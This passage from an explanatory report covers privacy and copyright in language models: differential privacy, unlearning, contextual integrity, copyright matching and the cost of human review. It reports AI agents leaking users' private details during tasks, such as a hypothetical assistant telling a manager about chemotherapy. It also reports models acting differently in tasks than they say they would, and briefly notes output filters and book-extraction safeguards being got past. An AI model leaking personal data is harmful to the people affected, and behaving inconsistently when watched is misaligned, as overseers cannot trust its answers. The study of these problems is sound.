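| One message | The influence of Alice's first message | Both of Bob's messages also point to the divorce. |
| One person's writing | The influence of everything Alice wrote | Bob's messages are his own writing, so Alice's protection does not cover them. |
| One secret | The influence of every message that points to the divorce | Someone must first find all those messages, including the one that mentions only custody. |

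Protecting secrets is what Alice would want, but it requires the judgement about content that differential privacy was meant to avoid.

Protecting everything a person wrote is still better than protecting single messages. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) explains that one person may type the same sensitive phrase several times. In tests reported in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), researchers planted unique sequences in users' data, and attempts to extract them succeeded much less often when protection applied to all of a user's data than when it applied to individual records.

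Protecting more text as a single unit sometimes makes a model's predictions only slightly worse. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) increased the protected unit from two text sequences to 50 while keeping ε at 1. For one version of GPT-2, an older language model, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose only from 21.83 to 22.87.

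Per-person protection requires knowing who wrote what. An email provider has that information, but a developer who collects web pages generally does not. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement of VaultGemma, write that protecting users rather than sequences would be better where data maps clearly to users. They explain that VaultGemma, which protects sequences, has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. Such facts can include a widely repeated rumour about a private person as well as the name of a capital city.

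### What private training costs in accuracy

Noise hides useful details as well as private ones. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without differential privacy, and with GPT-2 1.5B from 2019. The first three rows come from Google's technical report. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), which had each model write encyclopedia articles and used a program to check the claims against Wikipedia.

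| Test (scores in %) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Supported claims in articles about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Supported claims in articles about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

The loss is largest on general knowledge, where a model has to recall particular facts. The science result is more surprising because the two models score about the same, even though those Wikipedia articles did not exist when GPT-2 was trained and were probably in VaultGemma's training data.

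Ramesh and colleagues measured how often a fact must appear in training data for a model to learn it. They invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 rounds. Without privacy noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per round. At an ε of 30, which is already a weak privacy guarantee, a fact had to appear 60 times per round, or 900 times in all, for the model to learn it. At an ε of 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per round.

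This loss led the privately trained models to state more falsehoods, although a model could in principle say "I don't know" more often instead. Noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, so the model guesses at facts that a normal model would have learned, as with Kalai's birthday. The researchers did not test training that encourages models to abstain, which might recover part of the loss.

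Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset, costs less. After private fine-tuning on new articles about AI, 33.8% of a model's claims were supported at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at an ε of 8, compared with 37.7% without privacy. The model had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at an ε of 8 it had apparently learned nothing from the articles. Private fine-tuning also protects only the new data, so anything the model memorised in its original training remains in the model.

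### Output filters and unlearning

An output filter can do exactly what it was designed to do and still let private data through. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes a filter that blocked every verbatim copy of the training text, but Ippolito and colleagues got past it by asking for the same material in a slightly different style. Similarly, a filter that matches "07700 900142" will block those digits but may pass "oh double-seven double-oh, then nine hundred, one four two".

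The filter also leaves the memorised data in the model. This matters most when a developer releases the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

With unlearning, engineers try to remove the data itself. One reason to do this is that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The surest method is to repeat the whole training run without the record. Engineers can reduce that work by training separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data, then retraining only the part trained on the record. More often, they adjust the finished model so that it is less likely to produce the private text, or so that it produces a substitute instead.

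A model that passes a test right after unlearning can still leak the information later. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) cites several studies in which forgotten information came back after later changes to the model. Developers change their models often, so they would have to repeat the test after each change. They also have to decide how much to remove. To make a model forget Alice's divorce, for example, they would also have to deal with related information such as Bob's question about custody.

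Models can permanently lose private details, at least under controlled conditions. When Wei and colleagues inserted the biographies only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them. A developer could therefore place sensitive material early in training, but this does not help someone who asks for erasure after training ends.

### Contextual integrity

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to move her Tuesday meeting. The assistant searches her email, finds a message from a clinic, and writes to her manager: "She can't make Tuesday because she has chemotherapy." The sentence contains no data memorised in training. A filter for names and numbers wouldn't block it, and the manager already knows who she is.

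In her 2004 article "Privacy as Contextual Integrity", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory that explains what went wrong. On her view, whether a flow of information violates privacy depends on whether it follows the norms of the setting it belongs to, not simply on whether the information is private or public. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features of a flow, all of which must fit those norms.

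| Feature | The clinic's message | The assistant's message |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject (whom it is about) | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The clinic | The assistant, on her behalf |
| Recipient | The woman | Her manager |
| Information type | A chemotherapy appointment | A chemotherapy appointment |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which it passes) | Medical confidence | None that she agreed to |

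The person and the information are the same in both columns, so a program that examines only the words cannot tell the proper flow from the improper one. It would also have to account for who will read the message and what the woman would accept, which may depend on whether she has already told her manager about the treatment.

The theory also covers inferences. A shopping assistant that filters for maternity clothes reveals to the shop that its user may be pregnant, even if it never types the word. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites a test on live shopping sites in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using other software) overshared five times as often through actions, such as clicks, as through written text. Checking only what the agents write would miss most of these leaks.

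Wei and colleagues tested whether language models can infer facts about people from conversations in their training data. They trained models on chats whose participants had assigned traits and hobbies, then described a participant and asked which of ten usernames matched. When the chats appeared 64 times in training, the larger model chose correctly up to 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Going from username to description, it did little better than chance. Inference of this kind is possible, but still unreliable in these fairly small models.

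### Tests of assistants and agents

Researchers now test agents on realistic tasks in which some of the available information should not be passed on. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks involving email, calendars, documents and messages. The agents' leakage rates in single runs ranged from 32.5% to 94.4%. Running each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points.

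Leakage varied widely with the kind of information. It averaged 17.1% for credit-card details and 29.4% for US social security numbers, but 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Card numbers are easy to recognise because they look alike and are sensitive almost everywhere. The agents did worst when they had to judge the setting, as with a booking that may be harmless to share with a travel companion but revealing to an employer.

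The figures are lower for office work. *CI-Work* (2026) tested whether agents could pass on the essential facts from company records while holding back the sensitive ones. Violation rates ran from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3, both models from early 2025. Without the requirement to pass on the essential facts, an agent could avoid leaks by sending nothing.

All these rates come from tasks designed to contain something worth withholding, so they are much higher than the share of everyday requests that end in a leak. The leaks are also not inevitable. *Capable but Careless* (2026) shows two scenarios, one of them about calendar availability, in which other agents leaked but Claude Opus 4.7 finished the task without leaking. Better models may therefore prevent some of these leaks.

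However, a model that shows good judgement in conversation may still leak private information during a task. *IDP-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models often behaved differently when they carried out a task than when they answered direct questions about it. A company that only asks its assistant whether it would share a diagnosis has therefore not tested how the assistant handles one during a task.

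Limits outside the model are more dependable where they apply. If the assistant has no access to the woman's medical email, it cannot pass on the contents, however poor its judgement. But the assistant chooses what to search for as it works, so nobody can list in advance the documents it will need. For example, the message that reveals the chemotherapy may also be the only one that explains why Tuesday won't work.

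### The reviewer reads it too

A human reviewer might catch the chemotherapy message before it goes out, but only by reading it, which creates another flow of private information. That does no harm if the woman reviews it herself, but a reviewer in her company's IT department would learn about her illness.

Research on leaks also exposes people's private details to the researchers. Diwan and colleagues read VaultGemma's replies and looked people up online to find out whether it had produced real people's details. They hid an email address and a phone number before publishing an example, but they had already seen both.

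The more records people review for leaks, the more private data they see. Suppose 40 of a hospital's 10,000 letters contain another patient's data. A reviewer who reads every letter sees the medical details of 10,000 patients to protect about 40. Reading a random sample of 200 letters exposes far fewer patients, but finds less than one faulty letter on average.

Access limits reduce the harm by restricting review to people who may properly see the information. A doctor who checks a letter to her own patient learns almost nothing new, whereas an outside contractor learns everything in the letter. The hospital can also give each reviewer only the letters from one clinic and withdraw access when the check is finished. The doctor will still see any stray name of another patient, but she already has a duty of confidence. This arrangement uses expensive staff and is hard to copy on a platform where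 the reviewer has no existing relationship with the user.

Masking hides identifiers before the reviewer sees the text. If software replaces each name with a consistent label, the reviewer can see that a letter addressed to "Patient A" contains test results for "Patient B" and stop it without learning either name. If each letter has five identifiers and the software catches 99% of them, someone who reads all 10,000 letters sees 500 identifiers instead of 50,000. The remaining text may still identify a patient who has a rare illness and an unusual job.

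Masking for review has the same faults as scrubbing for training. A program that mistakes a medication quantity for a date of birth will hide the number a reviewer needs to catch a 50-milligram dose that should have been 5. The hospital can let reviewers uncover a masked item when they need it, and log each time they do. The reviewer can check the dose without seeing the patient's address.

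## Why can't software settle whether an output infringes copyright?

A copied paragraph should be easier to catch than a privacy leak. The textbook behind the hospital's letter is a published work, so a program can compare it with the letter and report the longest run of words they share. Some companies already run checks like this. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro began to reproduce certain books, including *The Hunger Games* and *Sapiens*, it often returned an empty answer with the book's title and the position of the match.

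Software can find text in an output that matches an existing work, but a match does not by itself establish infringement. A court would also ask whether copyright protects the shared words, whether the copier had a licence, and whether the law excuses the copying. Even what counts as a match is open to dispute, because somebody has to choose how long the shared text must be.

### How long a match must be

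The usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, makes a coincidental match unlikely, because the number of possible wordings multiplies with each extra word. Many novels could contain "two cups on the table", but two writers will hardly ever produce the same 37 words independently. This threshold is a standard of evidence about models and isn't a rule of copyright law.

In September 2026 Cooper argued that Liu and colleagues had set their threshold for copying far too low. Liu's team had given three models extra training, shown them summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books, and asked them to write each passage in full. They collected 100 attempts per passage and counted a word of the book as reproduced if it fell within a match of five or more words. On this measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

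Pooling the attempts makes chance matches more likely, because 100 attempts at every passage produce about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The summaries could also give away the wording. If a summary says that Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh, a capable model may write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and those eight words may match a novel that wasn't in its training data. Cooper also found that in 24 of 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single attempt reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its passage.

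The current version of Liu and colleagues' paper includes a breakdown by length of match, one of two things Cooper had found missing, though it does not mention the critique. In the larger of the two main sets of results, matches of at least five words cover an average of 49% of a book. That average falls to about 11% for matches of at least ten words, 6% for at least 20, and 3% for at least 50, so at the usual threshold of 37 words it would be between 3% and 6%. The threshold matters much less for a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in matches of 50 words or more, which chance cannot explain.

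The other is a test for chance matches. It compared what the models wrote for one book with the text of an unrelated book, and on average 11% of the unrelated book matched. The averages in the main results were 35% and 49%, so coincidence probably doesn't explain most of the coverage. This test cannot detect help from the summaries, because they didn't describe the unrelated book. However, the paper reports almost no relationship between how much wording a summary shared with its passage and the longest match a model produced. Running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended, as Cooper asks, would be a more direct test.

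The two sides also disagree about what the coverage figure would mean if correct. Liu and colleagues suggest that generated copies could replace the originals, and ask why anyone would still respect a paywall. Cooper replies that the matches are scattered fragments, mixed with text that is not in the book, and that a reader would need the book to pick them out and put them in order. Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book.

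In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long passages of copyrighted books from commercial models despite the companies' safeguards, so the dispute is not about whether models can reproduce books at all.

### Near access-freeness

A matching program works only after the model has written something, and only against works it has on file. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a guarantee that developers could build into the model itself. It relies on the fact that copyright forbids copying but allows coincidence. If two poets who have never read each other happen to write the same poem, neither infringes. The researchers therefore compare the model with a "safe" model that never saw the work:

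p(y|x) ≤ 2^k · safe(y|x)

Here x is the prompt and y is a possible output. The left side is the probability that the model gives that output, and safe(y|x) is the safe model's probability of giving it. The number k limits how far the first probability may exceed the second. If k is 1, the model may be at most twice as likely as the safe one to give the output, and if k is 10, at most 1,024 times as likely. Vyas and colleagues call this near access-freeness, because a copyright plaintiff normally has to show that the copier had access to the work.

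One way to meet the condition is to train two models on separate halves of the data and combine them. Suppose poem A is in the first half and poem B in the second, and each model recites the poem in its half of the data half the time. The combined model takes the lower of the two models' probabilities for every possible output, then scales these up so they add up to 100%.

| Output | Model 1 (saw poem A) | Model 2 (saw poem B) | Lower of the two | Combined model |
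|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Poem B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| All other texts, which both models treat alike | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The combined model can't write either poem because each is missing from one of the two original models. Every other text is twice as likely as it was in either original model, so k is 1. In reality, model 2 might have a tiny chance of writing poem A by luck. If that chance is one in a billion, the combined model's chance is about two in a billion.

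The method fails if both halves contain the same poem. Each model might then output the poem half the time, so the lower probability is 50% and the combined model outputs it just as often. Vyas and colleagues therefore assume that each work appears in only one training item, or in a known, limited number of them. Developers cannot be sure this is true, because deduplication programs miss edited copies, as they do with personal data.

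### How a model can meet the condition and still copy

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proves that near access-freeness does not rule out word-for-word copying. One weakness is that the limit applies to each prompt separately. With k at 1, thirty prompts can together raise a text's probability to 2^30, or about a billion, times what it was under the safe model. The limit therefore no longer rules out copying a text that the safe model had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing. In one of Cohen's proofs, a user who sends enough prompts can reconstruct the entire training set, however small k is.

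Taking the lower probability can also cause copying. Suppose a prompt describes only the ideas in poem A, and model 1 always outputs the poem itself. Model 2 was not trained on the poem and has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing it. Model 1 gives every other text a probability of zero, so poem A is the only possible output, and scaling up the probabilities makes it certain. The formula still holds for this prompt, but only with k at about 30, which is too high to limit anything. Cohen designed this model to test the definition, and accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many ordinary settings.

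Cohen also cites a legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that the comparison with a safe model rests on a misreading of the law. A person who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from elsewhere.

Cohen's own proposal protects "blameless" users, meaning those who would be very unlikely to produce something similar to a particular work if they used a model that was not trained on it. It guarantees that these users are also unlikely to copy the work when they use the real model. Someone who pastes in a poem and asks for it back gets no protection, because even a model that was not trained on the poem would return it.

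Cohen proves that differential privacy provides this guarantee if no protected expression appears in more than one training item, but the guarantee weakens as the number of copyrighted works in the data grows. With ε at 5 and 200,000 works, the user's risk can be up to e^5 × 200,000, or about 30 million, times their risk with the clean model. Someone writing a wedding speech who accepts a 10% risk of copying would therefore need a risk of about three in a billion with the clean model. (The paper gives one in a million, which does not fit its formula.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could reduce the clean-model risk to one in a million or one in a billion, but nobody, including the user, can check this.

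The training data is a further obstacle. Cohen thinks experts could prepare tens of thousands of suitably distinct items at considerable expense, but considers it hopeless to do the same for the data that trains a large general model. For the copying that still happens, the paper proposes that the company pay if the copied work appeared too often in its training data. Experts could count the appearances, but a court would still have to decide whether the output was a copy in the legal sense.

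### Why copyright is not a form of privacy

Near access-freeness and differential privacy both limit how much a single work can influence a model or its outputs. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023), Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues argue that this is the wrong aim for copyright. It suits privacy, because a patient may want her diagnosis to have no influence on what a model writes for other people, but copyright law encourages authors to learn from one another. It leaves ideas and facts free to use, and in most countries protection ends 70 years after the author's death. A strict limit on influence would therefore block many lawful outputs.

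The same limit can also cause software to miss infringement. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith allowed Andy Warhol to use her portrait of the singer Prince as a reference for one illustration, but he made 16 works from it. A model trained on Warhol's versions could reproduce her protected expression even if the photograph itself were removed from the training data.

Cohen agrees that no formula can replace copyright law, but thinks a guarantee can be useful without matching the law exactly. A guarantee that is too strict sacrifices some lawful outputs, while one that is too lenient fails at its purpose. Cohen's version therefore links a photograph to the works based on it and removes them together when defining the clean model. This answers the Warhol example in theory, but applying it requires someone to decide which works derive from which, and that is partly a legal question.

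### The questions that overlap does not answer

American courts test for substantial similarity in different ways. In the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the test is whether an ordinary audience would find the works alike in their "total concept and feel". Two novels could meet that test without sharing a sentence longer than a few words.

The court also has to separate protected expression from unprotected ideas, facts and methods. Elkin-Koren and colleagues discuss several cases in which the amount of copying did little to settle whether a work infringed.

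| Example | What the later work used | Shared material | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nichols v. Universal* | A story in which a Jewish father and an Irish father quarrel and their children marry | An outline of the plot | Lawful, because the outline was only an idea |
| *Baker v. Selden* | Charts, examples and descriptions from a book about a bookkeeping system | A large amount | Lawful, because they belonged to a method |
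| *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* | Lyrics and music from "Oh, Pretty Woman" in a rap parody | A large amount | The Supreme Court sided with the parodists on fair use |
| "E.T. phone home" | A line from the film | Three words | Copying can infringe, because the line captures the heart of the work |

A program that treated long matches as infringement and short ones as lawful would be right only about the first example. Lowering the length threshold to catch the film line would also flag many ordinary phrases.

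Fair use, the defence in the parody case, depends on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Software can measure part of the third factor, the amount taken. Judges weigh all four together, and three favourable factors do not guarantee that a defendant wins. The market effect depends on what buyers would do, which is why Cooper and Liu disagree over whether anyone could read scattered fragments in place of a book.

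A licence, such as one from the textbook's publisher, can make all these questions unnecessary. Checking for a licence is also the easiest part to automate, because a program can look one up if the records are complete and correct.

### Three rulings on AI models

Courts have begun to apply these rules to language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over the use of their books as training data. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over copying by OpenAI's models.

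| Case | What the court decided | Evidence that the model reproduced the works | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (United States) | Training was fair use, but the court did not dismiss the claims over pirated copies | The authors had no compelling evidence | Settled in 2025 |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (United States) | Meta's use of the books was fair use on the evidence presented | The authors had no compelling evidence | Ruling for Meta on fair use in 2025 |
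| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany) | Both the outputs and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies | Simple prompts were enough | Under appeal as of January 2026 |

The American rulings did not settle what happens when a model reproduces a book. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both courts noted a lack of evidence that this had happened. The courts also treated market harm differently. According to Liu and colleagues, the *Bartz* court rejected the argument that AI training harms authors by flooding the market with competing works. In *Kadrey*, as Cooper notes, Judge Chhabria wrote that this kind of harm could count against fair use, but that the plaintiffs had not demonstrated it. Better measurements could therefore change the result of a similar case even if the law stayed the same.

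The answer also depends on the country. In November 2025, the English High Court found no infringement in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* because the image model Stable Diffusion did not store the pictures it was trained on. The German court reached the opposite conclusion about memorised text. The rulings may be compatible, since the cases involved different models and evidence, but a developer cannot assume that a model one court accepts is lawful elsewhere. Liu and colleagues argue that proof of stored copies would expose developers to claims wherever they distribute a model, even if they trained it in a country that allows the training.

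Technical fixes can support a company's defence in these cases. When authors sued Google over its searchable database of scanned books, they argued that hackers might release the full texts. The court was impressed by Google's security measures and thought the danger hypothetical. The US Copyright Office took a similar view of AI in 2025, writing that the amount copied in training may count less heavily against a developer whose safeguards effectively limit what users can obtain. So a filter can help make training lawful even if it cannot identify which outputs are lawful. But Liu and colleagues warn that new ways around a filter may weaken a defence that once succeeded.

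### YouTube's Content ID

YouTube has matched copyrighted material automatically since 2007, longer than any AI company has. Its system, Content ID, compares each uploaded video with reference recordings supplied by rights holders. If it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks its audience or directs its advertising revenue to the rights holder, depending on what the rights holder has chosen. The uploader can dispute the claim.

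YouTube processed a record 2.5 billion Content ID copyright claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before (Van der Sar, 2026, *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*). Automated detection produced more than 99% of the claims in 2024, and in most cases the rights holder chose to earn money from the video (TorrentFreak, *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*).

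*Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, cites YouTube's own figures for 2025. Uploaders disputed only 0.51% of copyright claims, and 67% of those disputes ended in their favour, which is about 34 of every 10,000 claims.

The figures cannot show that more than 99% of the claims were correct, because some uploaders may leave a mistaken claim undisputed. They may not understand the claim, may not care who receives a few pence of advertising revenue, or may worry about the consequences of losing. If the rights holder rejects both the dispute and a later appeal, it can ask for the video to be removed, and the uploader's channel may receive a formal penalty called a copyright strike.

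Assuming that every successful dispute involved a wrong claim, the published figures are consistent with an error rate of about 0.34% if uploaders dispute all the wrong claims they receive, or nearly 7% if they dispute only one in 20.

A successful dispute doesn't prove that the software was wrong either. The rights holder who made the claim reviews the dispute first, and the claim lapses if they don't respond within 30 days. In a small study of 29 disputed claims that Arnórsson and colleagues cite, rights holders explicitly gave up eight and let the other 21 expire. An expired claim may have been wrong, or the rights holder may not have thought it worth the time to defend.

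Measuring the error rate requires testing claims whether or not anyone objects to them. Arnórsson and colleagues did this by uploading music whose copyright status they knew. Content ID flagged about 90% of works represented by major record labels but only about 50% of others. It also flagged nearly half of the uploads that should not have received a claim. The uploads were test cases rather than a sample of ordinary videos, so this does not mean that half of all YouTube's claims are wrong.

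The researchers found that the matching was generally accurate. Many of the wrong claims came from incomplete or unverified information about who owned the music. Content ID does not require rights holders to state when a copyright expires, so a composition can stay in the database after its copyright has ended. The software may then identify the music correctly but still send the advertising revenue to someone with no right to it.

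## What does checking cost as volume grows?

The review load is the number of outputs that need review multiplied by the time each one takes. YouTube's 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025 were far too many for people to examine individually. At one minute each, they would take about 42 million hours, a year's work for roughly 21,000 people. Few organisations handle that much, but the same calculation applies to a hospital's letters or a journal's manuscripts.

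### The price of a million checks

If each check takes three minutes, checking a million outputs takes 50,000 hours, a year's work for 25 people. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of paralegals at $61,010 in May 2024, or about $29 an hour. At that rate the million checks cost about $1.5 million in wages, or $1.47 per output, before the employer pays for training, managers and office space.

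The three-minute figure is an assumption, and the cost rises in proportion to the time each check takes. Comparing a dose with a medication list may take seconds, while checking every citation in a legal brief may take a day.

If people still check every output, the wage bill stays the same when the AI system improves. Suppose 4% of the million outputs contain an error and the checkers catch 75% of them, as in the earlier example of wrong doses. They find 30,000 errors at about $49 each. If a technical fix cuts the error rate to 0.4%, they find 3,000 errors at about $490 each. The improved system is much safer, but the higher cost per error found gives a manager who wants to save money a better argument for cutting the checks.

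Checking takes less time per person when many people use the same output. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials for a university course, recommends that a named tutor check them before release, especially on large introductory courses, where checking takes the least time per student. Ten hours of checking for 500 students comes to 72 seconds per student, whereas the time spent checking a letter to one patient serves only that patient. The study adds that universities should count tutors' checking time in staff workloads, because otherwise teachers on insecure contracts will do it unpaid.

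### When load overtakes capacity

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for real review as:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs people must review in a given period, L is the reviewer time needed to check each one properly, and C is the reviewer time available. L matters as much as V. A patent application with three claims and ten pages takes far less time to review than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references, although each adds one to V.

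Suppose a patent office has 20,000 hours of examiner time a year and receives applications that need 10,000. The load grows by 30% a year, compounded. The table compares capacity fixed at 20,000 hours, capacity fixed at 40,000 hours, and capacity that starts at 20,000 hours and grows by 2,000 a year, since hiring usually adds a similar number of people each year.

| Year | Load (hours) | Fixed capacity | Capacity with steady hiring | Doubled fixed capacity |
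|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 13,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 16,900 | 20,000 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 21,970 | 20,000 | 26,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 28,561 | 20,000 | 28,000 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 37,129 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 6 | 48,268 | 20,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 |

To find the exact moment of overtaking, set the two quantities equal. After t years the load is W₀(1 + g)^t, where W₀ is the starting load and g its growth rate. Capacity is C₀(1 + at), where C₀ is the starting capacity and a is the share of it that hiring adds each year. Dividing both by W₀, and writing s for the starting ratio of capacity to load, gives:

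(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

t = [ln s + ln(1 + at)] / ln(1 + g)

The left side of the first equation grows by a constant percentage and the right side by a constant amount, so the load always exceeds capacity eventually. With steady hiring, t appears on both sides of the second equation and has to be found by trial, which gives 3.9 years in this example. With fixed capacity, a is zero and the formula simplifies to ln s / ln(1 + g), which here is ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years.

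Doubling a fixed capacity adds ln 2 to the top of the fraction, so at 30% growth it gives the office another 2.6 years, whatever the office's current size. Slowing growth reduces the bottom of the fraction instead. Halving growth to 15% extends the original 2.6 years to 5.0, slightly less than the 5.3 years that come from doubling capacity. But a second halving, to 7.5%, extends the time to 9.6 years, compared with 7.9 for a second doubling of capacity.

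Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and no institution has fitted it to its own records of review time and error rates. The evidence that V is growing is stronger than the evidence that L is. Naito expects L to rise because reviewers can no longer tell where a statement came from, but says nobody has measured the effect.

The argument also applies only to work where errors can cause serious harm, no mechanical test can settle whether an output is correct, a person or organisation must answer for mistakes, and anyone may submit. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals meet these conditions. The hospital does not, because the number of letters depends on the number of patients. Checking its letters may be expensive, but the workload will not grow beyond what the staff can handle.

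### Whether capacity can compound too

The model's pessimistic result depends on capacity growing linearly. If better tools make each reviewer 20% faster every year, capacity compounds as well, and the patent office in the example keeps up with its load for 8.7 years with no extra staff. If the tools make reviewers 30% faster every year, the load never catches up with capacity.

Naito replies that tools raise a reviewer's output by a limited factor, and that the number of trained reviewers can't grow as fast as the volume of AI-assisted writing. This argument is convincing about hiring but less so about software, since the progress that speeds up drafting could also speed up checking, for example by finding the passage behind each citation. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on AI in research, argues that more capable models can help with verification, but that they also produce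 more connected material to verify and take researchers into fields they know less well. The outcome depends on whether the capacity to check or the amount to be checked grows faster, and on how far an AI reviewer can replace a human one.

Another objection is that many outputs need no human review at all. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes verification as the new bottleneck in much office work, but makes an exception for software engineering, where automated tests check much of the work. V counts only the outputs that a person must review. If total output grows by 30% a year while the share that needs a person falls by 23% a year, the review load stays level. How safe this is depends on how well an organisation chooses which outputs to leave unreviewed.

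### Is the volume rising?

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), by Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues, is the source of the most widely cited figure. It found that scientists who began drafting with language models posted 23.7% to 89.3% more preprints (papers released before peer review), depending on field and background.

That figure may be too high. The researchers dated each scientist's adoption from the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts as AI-assisted. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out that months with more papers are more likely to produce a flag. If the detector has a 20% chance of flagging any given paper, a month with one paper has a 20% chance of a flag and a month with three has a 49% chance. The months before the first flag are unflagged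 by definition, so they tend to be months with fewer papers. Output then appears to rise after "adoption" even if the scientist's underlying productivity hasn't changed.

To test this, Renault and colleagues repeated the analysis with flags unrelated to AI. When they flagged abstracts that contained "data", "paper" or "find", output seemed to rise by about 45%, compared with about 43% in their replication of the original analysis. Flags assigned at random produced an apparent rise of about 35%. They conclude that this method cannot measure AI's effect on productivity, not that AI has no effect.

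Simple counts avoid the problem and also show a rise. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the largest preprint server, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. At that growth rate, about 40% a year, doubling a fixed capacity would keep up for only two years. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

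Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, separated the growth of AI research from growth elsewhere. Until late 2025, the number of papers outside computer science grew by about 8% a year, close to arXiv's historical rate. It has since been 17% above that trend. The rise above trend began a few months after companies released AI agents that could carry out long tasks on their own. Mathematics papers increased from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, while experimental particle physics, which depends on large teams and machines, had no similar rise. The counts don't show which papers used AI or how good they are, and the link to agents is inferred from the timing and the differences between fields.

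arXiv has responded by restricting what people may submit. In 2025, as The Decoder reported, it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. From 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two new papers a month, which Boboris describes as a stopgap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that October brought a new record of 42,152 submissions, 52% more than in the previous October.

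Contaldi's figures help explain why the cap had so little effect. Two-thirds of the growth in mathematics came from a larger number of authors, and only 23.5% of that September's papers had an author with three or more that month, so the cap could not have stopped the rest. A limit on the number of papers may also lead people to put more into each one, which would raise L while V stayed level. Naito notes a similar effect in patents. Where applicants pay for extra claims but not for extra length, descriptions have grown longer for two decades.

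Patent filings are less consistent. The Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026) records 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, up from 30,507 in November. The total for the year was 358,313, about 17% more than in 2024, and nearly all of that increase came in December. Japanese trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, but the office's figures don't show the cause, and a single month's surge isn't evidence of compound growth.

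The surge had not visibly slowed examination when the office published its annual report. Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office publishes its yearly status report for 2026* found no major change in how long applicants wait for a first response. This is only mildly reassuring, because applicants in Japan can wait up to three years before requesting examination, so much of the December work may not have reached examiners yet.

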